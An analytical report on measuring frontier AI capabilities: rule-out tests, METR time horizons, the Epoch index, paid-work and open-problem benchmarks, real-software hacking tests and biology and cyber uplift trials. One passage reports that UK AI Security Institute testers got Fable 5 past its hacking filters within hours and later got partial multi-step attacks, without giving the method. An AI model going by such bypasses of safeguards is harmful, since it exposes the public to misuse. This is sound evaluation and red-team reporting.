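A stricter rule would treat a model as dangerous once it passes the rule-out tests, unless the developer has other good evidence that it is not. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic had done the same in 2025, when it applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model needed them.

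The numbers from the worked example help to show when such a rule is worth its cost. Let $p$ be the chance that the model is dangerous, $L$ the harm that the safeguards would then prevent, and $C$ their cost if the model is harmless. The safeguards are worth applying if

$$pL>(1-p)C.$$

After a model passes a saturated test, $p$ is still about 10%, so the harm prevented has to be at least about nine times the harm the precaution causes. This is clearly the case for a filter that might prevent a pandemic but sometimes blocks a biology student, though it may not be for withholding a model from everyone because of a vaguer danger.

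The result of the saturated test barely affects this calculation, since $p$ was also 10% before the test. The rule shifts the burden of proof, so a developer can no longer act as if its model were harmless just because nobody has shown otherwise.

Fable 5's filters give some idea of how safeguards affect legitimate users. They cover hacking, biology and a few other subjects, and blocked requests usually go to a weaker model. Anthropic says it put wide coverage ahead of precision in order to release the model sooner. In September, it said the filters for Fable 5.1 would raise fewer false alarms but would still block some harmless requests. The people most affected include biology researchers and security specialists, who need to study attacks in order to prevent them. Because the weaker model can often still help, the loss from each blocked request seems modest, but a very large number of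 requests are affected.

The safeguards also prevent less harm if people can get around them. Within a few hours, testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a way to make Fable 5 answer single questions about hacking that its filters should have blocked. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one. This lowers $L$, which weakens the case for imposing filters on a model that is probably harmless.

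The rule would be much more severe for open-weight models. Users can remove the safeguards or run the model without filters, so a developer required to guarantee these protections might be unable to publish the model at all. With a saturated test, the rule would cover many small, cheap models as well as the strongest ones.

These objections are strongest if every saturated test triggers the same burdensome safeguards, but some precautions are easy to take. Anthropic had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the researcher threshold. The company could therefore examine what might go wrong with Opus 4.6 without first settling the difficult question of whether it had crossed that threshold. It seems reasonable to require such a report and more outside testing as soon as a rule-out test saturates,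 but to restrict release only when there is direct evidence of danger, such as Mythos Preview's ability to attack real software.

A rule of this kind would suit the manipulation test for Mythos 5.1. The test used simulated people, who are a poor substitute for real ones, so the model's high score does not show that it could manipulate the public. But a low score would have been an argument for the model's safety, and without that argument it warrants at least closer examination.

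A rule that places burdens on developers whose models pass a test also gives them a reason to choose tests that their models will fail. A developer could comply by making its tests so hard that even a dangerous model would fail them. CASP's organisers avoid a similar conflict by not letting assessors compete in the categories they judge. Likewise, someone other than the developer would need to choose the safety tests and set the limits before the model is ready.

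## Scales without a fixed top: time horizons and combined indices

Anyone who sets a safety limit before a model is ready needs a scale that will still work when the model arrives. Unlike a percentage, two newer scales have no maximum. METR's time horizon rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one number. Both still need tasks that the best models fail.

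### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, nearly all from software work. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

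METR first timed software engineers and other specialists, who had about five years' experience on average, over more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. METR had no such times for 21 of the tasks, so its researchers estimated them.

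Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times, and METR recorded how often it succeeded. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is how long the task takes a human, and $\beta$ controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response model with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the AI model's time horizon.

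The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) writes it as

$$h_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. A ratio of five implies a $\beta$ of about 0.86, so a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would reach 80% only on tasks shorter than about two and a half hours, and 99% only on tasks of three or four minutes. METR does not report horizons at 99%, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

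A time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

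In Kwa and colleagues' data, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. An ordinary exam could hardly have compared these two models, because GPT-2 would fail almost every question hard enough to test o3.

Measuring tasks by how long they take people allows comparison across different sets of tasks. A score of 60% on MMLU has no equivalent on GPQA, but an hour of a programmer's work is meant to be the same amount on old tasks as on new ones. METR can therefore drop easy tasks, add long ones and continue the same chart. It did this in January 2026, enlarging the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR 2026). Although the method stayed the same, the new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days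 to 89.

### Running out of long tasks

The new set lasted only a few months. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the ends of that interval are 13 months of progress apart.

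To measure a horizon precisely, METR needs many tasks of about that length, so that the model passes some and fails others. The set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes and four reliably. With so few failures, the estimated 50% horizon depends heavily on the slope of the fitted curve, and a slightly flatter curve makes it much longer. If $\beta$ is 0.86, a ten-minute task gives only about a tenth as much information about a 12-hour horizon as a 12-hour task does. METR also had to guess the completion times for more of the long tasks, because few people had completed them.

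METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, and that it would have to build more. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

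METR could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5 in June because of the same shortage. METR's tasks had saturated, even though the time horizon has no fixed top. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR (2026) wrote that it would need more hard ones to set a limit by testing alone. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own.

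### The update of November 2026

METR published a new version on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The new set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

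*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). That is nearly twice as fast as the trend from 2019 to 2025. It is slower than January's estimate of 89 days, but this need not mean progress has slowed, because the change of tasks in January moved the estimate by 20 days on its own.

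The result also allows a rough check on Cotra's forecasts. In January she expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. After the Opus 4.6 result, she guessed the horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. A working week is about 40 hours, so her first forecast was too low. Her second may turn out too high, though companies have released stronger models since GPT-6 Astra.

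The models did much worse on work that requires judgement. In one of METR's new tasks, a model had to design a test for AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did less well than humans. A likely reason is that developers improve their models by rewarding them for answers that a program can check, which works well for code and mathematics. It is much harder to reward a good choice of research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised by the results.

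Test design is a promising alarm because the models score zero on it, so the first design that METR's staff want to use would be a clear change. The zero is weaker evidence of how far behind the models are. If the staff had scored 20 designs, 20 failures would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%. People's first ideas for AI tests are often poor too, so it would help to have the staff score human and AI designs without knowing which were which. The grading task is easier to interpret because it has a human comparison.

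These tasks are also hard to place on the chart. A person may need five minutes or five weeks to think of a good test, and the time has little to do with how good the test is. A model's horizon could therefore keep doubling while its judgement hardly improved.

### How long a set of tasks lasts

A simple formula shows how long a new set of tasks will stay useful. If the best model's horizon is now $h_0$ and doubles every $D$ months, it will be $h_0\times 2^{T/D}$ after $T$ months. It reaches the longest task, of length $L$, after

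$$T=D\log_2\frac{L}{h_0}$$

months.

| Longest task compared with present horizon | Life if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Life if it doubles every 6.8 months (207 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 6.8 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 23 months |
| 100 times | 24 months | 45 months |

The formula would have worked quite well for METR's earlier tasks. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the horizon was 110 minutes. METR later judged its measurements to be reliable up to 16 hours, nearly nine times as long. At the faster rate, that gives a life of about 11 months, or until March 2026. METR posted its warning in May. Using the longest task in the set, which took 30 hours, would have given more than 14 months, but one task is not enough to estimate a horizon, so it is safer to take $L$ as the length up to which there are plenty of tasks.

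Tasks ten times as long as the present horizon would take a person about 400 hours each, or ten working weeks. METR has typically had about four people attempt each task. Thirty such tasks with four attempts each would need 48,000 hours of skilled work, 19 times as much as the original study. At an assumed $100 an hour, the wages alone would be $4.8 million. Many of the attempts would probably yield no usable completion time, because only 286 of the 558 attempts at METR's original longer tasks succeeded.

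Even if everyone worked at the same time, the timing would take ten weeks of the year the tasks were going to last. The tasks have to be written and checked first, and METR takes another week or two to evaluate each new model.

Doubling the length of the tasks doubles the hours of human work but keeps them useful for only another 3.6 months. To gain another year, METR would need tasks of 4,000 hours, about two years' work for one person. Unless AI progress slows a great deal, nobody can keep up by timing people on whole tasks.

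METR and others therefore rely on estimates. In the 228-task set, 29% of the tasks had no valid measured time, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses AI models' performance on a task to predict how long it would take people, which avoids a separate human study for each benchmark. This would be much cheaper, but METR's scale is informative because the human times are independent of AI results. If AI results determine a task's length, a model's time horizon partly measures how it compares with other models.

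Cotra more basically doubts whether very long tasks exist in the same sense as short ones. Several people can easily share a software project that would take one of them a year, which they can't usefully do with fixing one small bug. Most such projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. METR already excludes the simplest collections, so it does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task.

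If every long project could be divided this way, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work through projects of any size, with some copies managing others, and its horizon would become meaningless, or infinite. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months and require someone who understands the whole. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring such projects by the calendar time a large team would need. That might be a better measure of difficulty, but timing whole teams would cost even more than timing individuals.

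### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index fits an item response model to all the published scores at once, treating each test as a single question, so it does not require timing people. AI models do not all have to take the same tests. One that was never tested on MMLU can still have an index number if its other scores connect it with models that were.

Suppose an older model scores 50% on test X and 12% on test Y, and both tests have a slope of one. Y is then two units harder than X. If a newer model scores 73% on Y, its ability is one unit above Y's difficulty and three units above the older model's ability. If the older model had never taken Y, and no other model had taken both tests, there would be no way to compare the two models, because adding ten units to both Y's difficulty and the newer model's ability would leave the predicted scores unchanged.

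The scores that connect the tests also need to be well away from the top and bottom. Going from 50% to 51% raises the estimated ability by 0.04 units, but going from 97% to 98% raises it by 0.42. On a test with 100 questions, one wrong answer in the key can therefore move a model near the top as much as ten questions would in the middle. Faulty keys can also compress the scale. If MMLU's ceiling is 93.5% and the formula assumes 100%, even a perfect model would appear only 2.7 units above the test's difficulty.

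The index can thus continue after any one test saturates, as long as Epoch AI adds a harder test while the old one still separates some of the same models. That period can be short; for FrontierMath it was less than two years. If the hardest tests all saturated before replacements were ready, the index would still produce a number for a new model, but with a very wide margin of error. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version of the index that estimates this uncertainty better, but only harder tests can solve the underlying problem.

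Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain that Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie ability to an outside measure such as human time, but that the resulting number is harder to interpret. A horizon of 40 hours suggests what sort of job a model might do, while an index value describes only how the model compares with other models. The gap between two index values also depends on the assumed shape of the curve as well as the data.

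### What the statistical criticism changes

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. They estimated the relation from the data instead, and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, it rises by roughly the same amount with each doubling. So going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

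Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach did, on all 12 measures they tried. The largest changes were for six models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original margins of error. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. The criticism therefore changes the estimates for models from the GPT-4 period more than those for recent models.

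Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart is apparently a good measure of ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

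The criticism could matter more for the new, longer tasks. Difficulty may not keep rising steadily with length after the first 30 hours. If there is another flat stretch, say between a week and a month, a small improvement in models could make the horizon jump fourfold. If difficulty starts rising faster with length, the horizon could stall while models continue to improve. To find out, METR would have to plot difficulty against human time for the new tasks.

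METR bases its estimates of how long people take on tasks only on successful attempts, and treats the average as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, carried the uncertainty in those times through the calculation, which widened the margins of error on the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An increase is expected, because people who give up on a task would probably have needed longer than those who finished. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

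The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because if all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too, and the ratio between any two models stays the same. A 2.3-fold error also matters less for forecasts than it seems to, because it amounts to about four months of progress at the present rate.

If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

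The choice of whom to time matters even more outside METR's tasks. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on real changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR's published horizons are closer to the contractors' times, so a two-hour horizon corresponds roughly to what a new recruit could do in two hours.

This may explain part of a much larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on work inside their companies. The horizons, extrapolated from the Epoch index, were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the companies' figures use the times of experienced staff, familiarity with the work could account for a factor of five to 18, leaving a factor of roughly two to eight unexplained. Naam also finds that OpenAI's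 internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted, which familiarity would not explain. Four months is a short period, but slower growth on real work would be a more serious objection than a lower level.

Kwa and colleagues had looked for such a difference in growth. They rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. In other areas, the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of whether models succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found little relationship between the two for video-understanding tasks.

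There is good evidence that time horizons on well-defined software tasks have grown exponentially, and that the best models can do far longer tasks than those of a year ago. Any one model's horizon is uncertain by a factor of two or more. It is even less certain how many hours of ordinary work, in software or any other field, the same model could take over.

### Tying either scale to a safety threshold

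To use a time horizon in a safety framework, a developer would have to name a dangerous project and estimate how long it would take skilled people. A model whose horizon is far shorter than that may still be unsafe to release. With a $\beta$ of 0.86, a model with a 40-hour horizon has a 12% chance of completing a 400-hour project. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 72% of the time. They are probably far from independent, since Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases. Even so, 12% is too high when the project could cause a catastrophe. For the chance to fall to 1%, the horizon would have to be about two hours, and GPT-5's was already longer. This part of the curve is the least tested, so the two-hour figure is very rough.

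A developer making this argument would also need an upper limit on the horizon, which is the first figure to become unreliable when long tasks run out. For Opus 4.6, the upper limit in March was 66 hours, more than five times the central estimate. METR's tasks are also mostly about software. Someone making a biological weapon may be stuck on one short step that depends on rare knowledge, so a horizon in hours could fail to reflect the danger at all. A separate horizon for biology or hacking would need its own tasks and experts timed on them.

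Anthropic has found a way to use a combined index without deciding what level is dangerous. One threshold in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 concerns the speed of progress. A model crosses it when Anthropic's AI capabilities are improving, or are about to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. She cites METR's investigation inside the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which an internal version of the Epoch index rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before.

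Measuring how fast the index rises doesn't require saying what a point means, but a point must be worth the same at the top of the scale as lower down. Suppose the index rose by 10 points in the first year and 20 in the second. If the newest tests stretched the upper part of the scale by 30%, the second gain was about 15 points on the unstretched scale, and the rate of progress rose by 50% instead of doubling. Only the few tests that are not yet saturated determine the top of the scale, so an error of that size is hard to rule out. The index also cannot show whether AI caused the acceleration.

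Either scale would be more reliable as a trigger for further testing than as proof of safety. A regulator could require a full set of dangerous-capability tests whenever a model's index is clearly above that of the last model tested. This only requires knowing which model is more capable, which is a more reliable comparison than the size of the gap. The EU's AI Act relies on comparing models with the most advanced ones, and an index could provide that comparison even after individual benchmarks had saturated. A model trained mainly on biology might be dangerous despite a low index, so its developer would need to run the biology tests regardless of its index.

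## Real work, unsolved problems and trials with people

Combined indices and time horizons depend on a steady supply of tasks that people have written and can mark. Some researchers instead test AI on things that exist for other reasons, such as jobs that clients paid for, unsolved mathematical problems and software that millions of people use. Others measure how much better people do a task with an AI's help. These results are easier to connect with the real world than exam scores, but they usually cost more and take longer to get.

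### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans, logos and data analyses. To build it, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to start and the professional's finished work. The projects had taken people 28.9 hours on average and were worth about $144,000 in total. The organisers published ten of them and kept the other 230 as a private test set.

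An AI agent gets the brief and the files and submits its own version. No automatic grader can assess such a mixture of videos, drawings and spreadsheets, so three people each compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The majority decides whether the project passes, and the automation rate is the share of projects that do. Each judgement takes 11.4 minutes on average, so testing one model takes about 130 hours of people's time.

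In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Many failures were crude, such as a corrupted file or an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, partly because of better scaffolds, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

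The automation rate is also capped at 100%. The best score rose by 3.3 units on the Rasch scale in about a year, and at that pace it would reach 90% around September 2027. The practical ceiling may be well below 100%, because a second freelancer would not match the first one's work on every project either. The freelancers also chose which past projects to sell, and may have picked their better ones. Paying other freelancers to redo 50 projects would cost about $32,000 at the average project price and would give an estimate of the ceiling.

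The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This was weak evidence of careful judging because nearly every project failed, and two people who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues did check every accepted project again, which guards against undeserved passes. With an automation rate near 41%, random judges would agree only about half the time, so a new agreement figure would be much more informative. Judging has probably also become harder. An evaluator with at most 20 minutes will notice an eight-second video but may miss a wrong formula deep in a spreadsheet.

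The rate also counts a cheap logo the same as an expensive animation. The leading agent of October 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects, which made up only 1.2% of the total value. The index leaves out work that requires talking to a client or being part of a team, so even a perfect score would not show that an AI could hold a remote job.

Every agent scored below 3%, so the automation rate could hardly show progress. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also showed evaluators two AI versions of the same project and asked which was closer to acceptable. They turned the answers into ratings, with the freelancers' work fixed at 1,000. The agents' ratings ranged from 411 to 509, and newer models generally did better. Such a rating can reveal improvement long before the first success and has no upper limit, but it is noisier. When evaluators could choose either version or a tie, they agreed 57% of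 the time, while guessing would produce 33% agreement.

### Unsolved problems

An unsolved problem in mathematics has no answer key, and a solution is valuable whether a person or an AI finds it. Epoch AI has collected 50 such problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems, chosen so that a computer program can check a proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A proposed grid is easy to check, although finding one is very hard.

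Epoch AI runs each model four times on every problem, with a limit on how much it can write, and asks a mathematician to confirm any solution the checking program accepts. The main expense is paying mathematicians to write the problems and the checking programs. Epoch AI sells access to these programs to help cover the cost, and OpenAI is so far the only buyer. A buyer can check as many attempts as it likes. This may help it find a solution before its rivals, but the solution must still be correct.

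A correct solution to an unsolved problem is strong evidence of ability, because the model cannot have memorised it. In August 2026 Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution and credited three people and Claude. A group solved another of the problems, in algebra, that same month, but one member said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between human and AI contributions. Epoch AI first recorded that solution as human. In September it added a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was essential but did not work alone.

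People can only guess how hard an unsolved problem is until somebody solves it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the first of the Open Problems AI solved was a 2019 conjecture that the people who proposed it had tried and failed several times to prove. Epoch AI later removed it from the list after deciding in hindsight that it was not notable enough. That may be fair, but problems also tend to look easier once somebody has solved them. Epoch AI removed two more problems because its programs could not reliably recognise a correct solution, and another because it was no longer confident that a small enough solution existed. It estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so the highest possible score may be from 30 to 45 out of 50.

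*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoids some of these faults by asking for computer-checked proofs in Lean. A model can either prove or disprove a conjecture, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3%), and the other four models solved none.

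Those zeros are hard to interpret. A model with a 4% chance of success on each conjecture would fail all 68 about once in 16 tries. If two equally good models solve two conjectures between them, the same model will solve both about half the time, so the result does not show that GPT-6 Astra is better than the rest. A model may also find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. That obstacle is probably shrinking, since Anthropic says its newest models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

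Within three months of that test, AI had proved much more famous theorems. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The 3% score under a $300 limit was a poor guide to what the companies would soon achieve when they chose the problems and budgets themselves.

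The announced theorems are much better evidence of what AI can do at its best than of how often it succeeds. In a 2026 lecture quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". He added that outsiders often do not know how much a result cost or how much mathematicians guided the model. A benchmark with a fixed list of problems and a fixed budget addresses these complaints, but in June Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts at its Open Problems.

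Once a solution is public, nobody can repeat the test on that problem, because later models may learn the solution in training. The problems that remain are also likely to be harder. A model that solves three of them in 2027 might be much better than one that solved three in 2026, or a better idea about one topic might account for all three solutions. Seven of Bloom's problems concern the same kind of number set, and he concedes that a single new insight could settle them all, though he would be surprised.

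### Large programs and real software

Programming tasks can fall between a prepared exam and an open problem. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, each task requires a model to rebuild an entire program without seeing the original source code. The 25 programs include small utilities, tools for biologists and interpreters for programming languages. The new version must match the original's output exactly on a set of tests, some of them hidden. The original program supplies the right output for any input, so nobody has to write an answer key.

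Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, when the full benchmark came out in June 2026, according to The Decoder. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the model rebuilt one program in 14 hours for $251, a job that Epoch AI and METR think would take a person two to 17 weeks. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. No model had solved the hardest tasks.

Generous budgets make such a test expensive. For the public leaderboard, each model rebuilds 15 of the programs in two programming languages, three times in each language, for a total of 90 runs. At $251 a run, that would cost about $23,000 per model. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. A test that stops a model after $10 of spending would miss what it can do with a larger budget, which matters for safety because an attacker can also spend more.

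MirrorCode is still an unusually well-defined task. The model can compare its output with a perfect example at every step, and it never has to decide what the program should do. METR's judgement tasks, on which models did badly, are closer to that part of a programmer's job. Some models may also have seen the source code of well-known programs in training. Scores start at 56%, which leaves little room for improvement, although the makers could add larger programs more easily than an exam board could write harder questions.

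To test hacking ability, developers have moved from puzzles to software in real use. Anthropic's June 2026 system card includes tests on a version of the Firefox web browser and on projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically checks open-source software for faults. On tests of this general kind, Mythos 5 did far better than Claude Opus 4.8 but only modestly better than Mythos Preview.

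A high score here is much more closely tied to harm than a high score on a puzzle. If a model can break into the software that people run, an attacker with the same model could too, unless other defences stopped them. A high score is therefore direct evidence of danger, unlike a pass on a saturated rule-out test.

Evidence from tests on real targets also comes late. Scores on Cybench climbed for well over a year before the test saturated, and developers could have used that time to build safeguards. But scores on real targets may stay near zero until a model can do what people fear. By then the model exists, and its developer has to choose between withholding it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and releasing it with whatever filters are ready. A low score is also weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger, because attackers may have more time and better tools than the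 testers.

Real software also changes once somebody finds its flaws, because testers have to report serious ones so that the makers can fix them. If testers use the repaired version for the next model, the task is harder than it was for the last one. If they keep the old version, the published repairs may end up in the next model's training data.

### Trials in the laboratory

The other methods test an AI working on its own, but many of the feared harms involve a person who uses an AI for advice. An uplift trial tests this directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI and comparing how many succeed. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so a large enough difference can be attributed to the AI.

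*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, such as growing cells and joining pieces of DNA. The trial used a harmless virus. All participants could use the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

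The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So AI might have cut people's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group completed 21 of them at a higher rate. They then combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight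 than the main one.

The same models had outscored experts on written biology tests. One explanation is that novices could not tell when a model was wrong. Models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and people asked for the right materials at about the same rate with AI as without it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Another explanation is that people used the AI poorly. Two in five never sent it a picture. However, people who sent more pictures or used the AI more did no better at growing cells.

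The UK AI Security Institute reached a more worrying conclusion. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. Both findings can be right, since writing a plan is a different task from carrying it out, but the institute also says that novices with AI have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its own studies. The ratio is also hard to judge without the underlying rates. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% are both fivefold, but AI would help far more people in the second case.

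The institute commissioned a hacking trial from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI, attempted three simulated attacks. Almost nobody completed the harder ones. On the easiest, the success rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and five points higher among people with technical training, but most of the differences in the study were not statistically significant. If half the participants were novices, with about 39 given AI and 39 not, the margin of error on the 18-point difference could be as large as 22 points.

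The models in the RAND trial still had their safeguards, and half of the people using AI had at least one request refused. The trial therefore measured what a low-skilled attacker could do with an ordinary account. It is less useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities, which requires testing the model's full capabilities.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial has to be large enough to tell a real effect from luck. Suppose that a share $p_1$ of people succeed without AI and $p_2$ with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

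$$n = 7.85\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

people. The number 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. If AI raises success from 20% to 40%, the top of the fraction is 0.16 + 0.24 and the bottom is 0.04, so the trial needs 79 people per group.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
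|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 79 |
| 20% | 30% | 291 |
| 10% | 20% | 197 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |

Hong and colleagues had planned for a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, for which about 75 people per group would have been more than enough. But the tasks were much harder than experts and pilot tests had suggested, and there were so few successes that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

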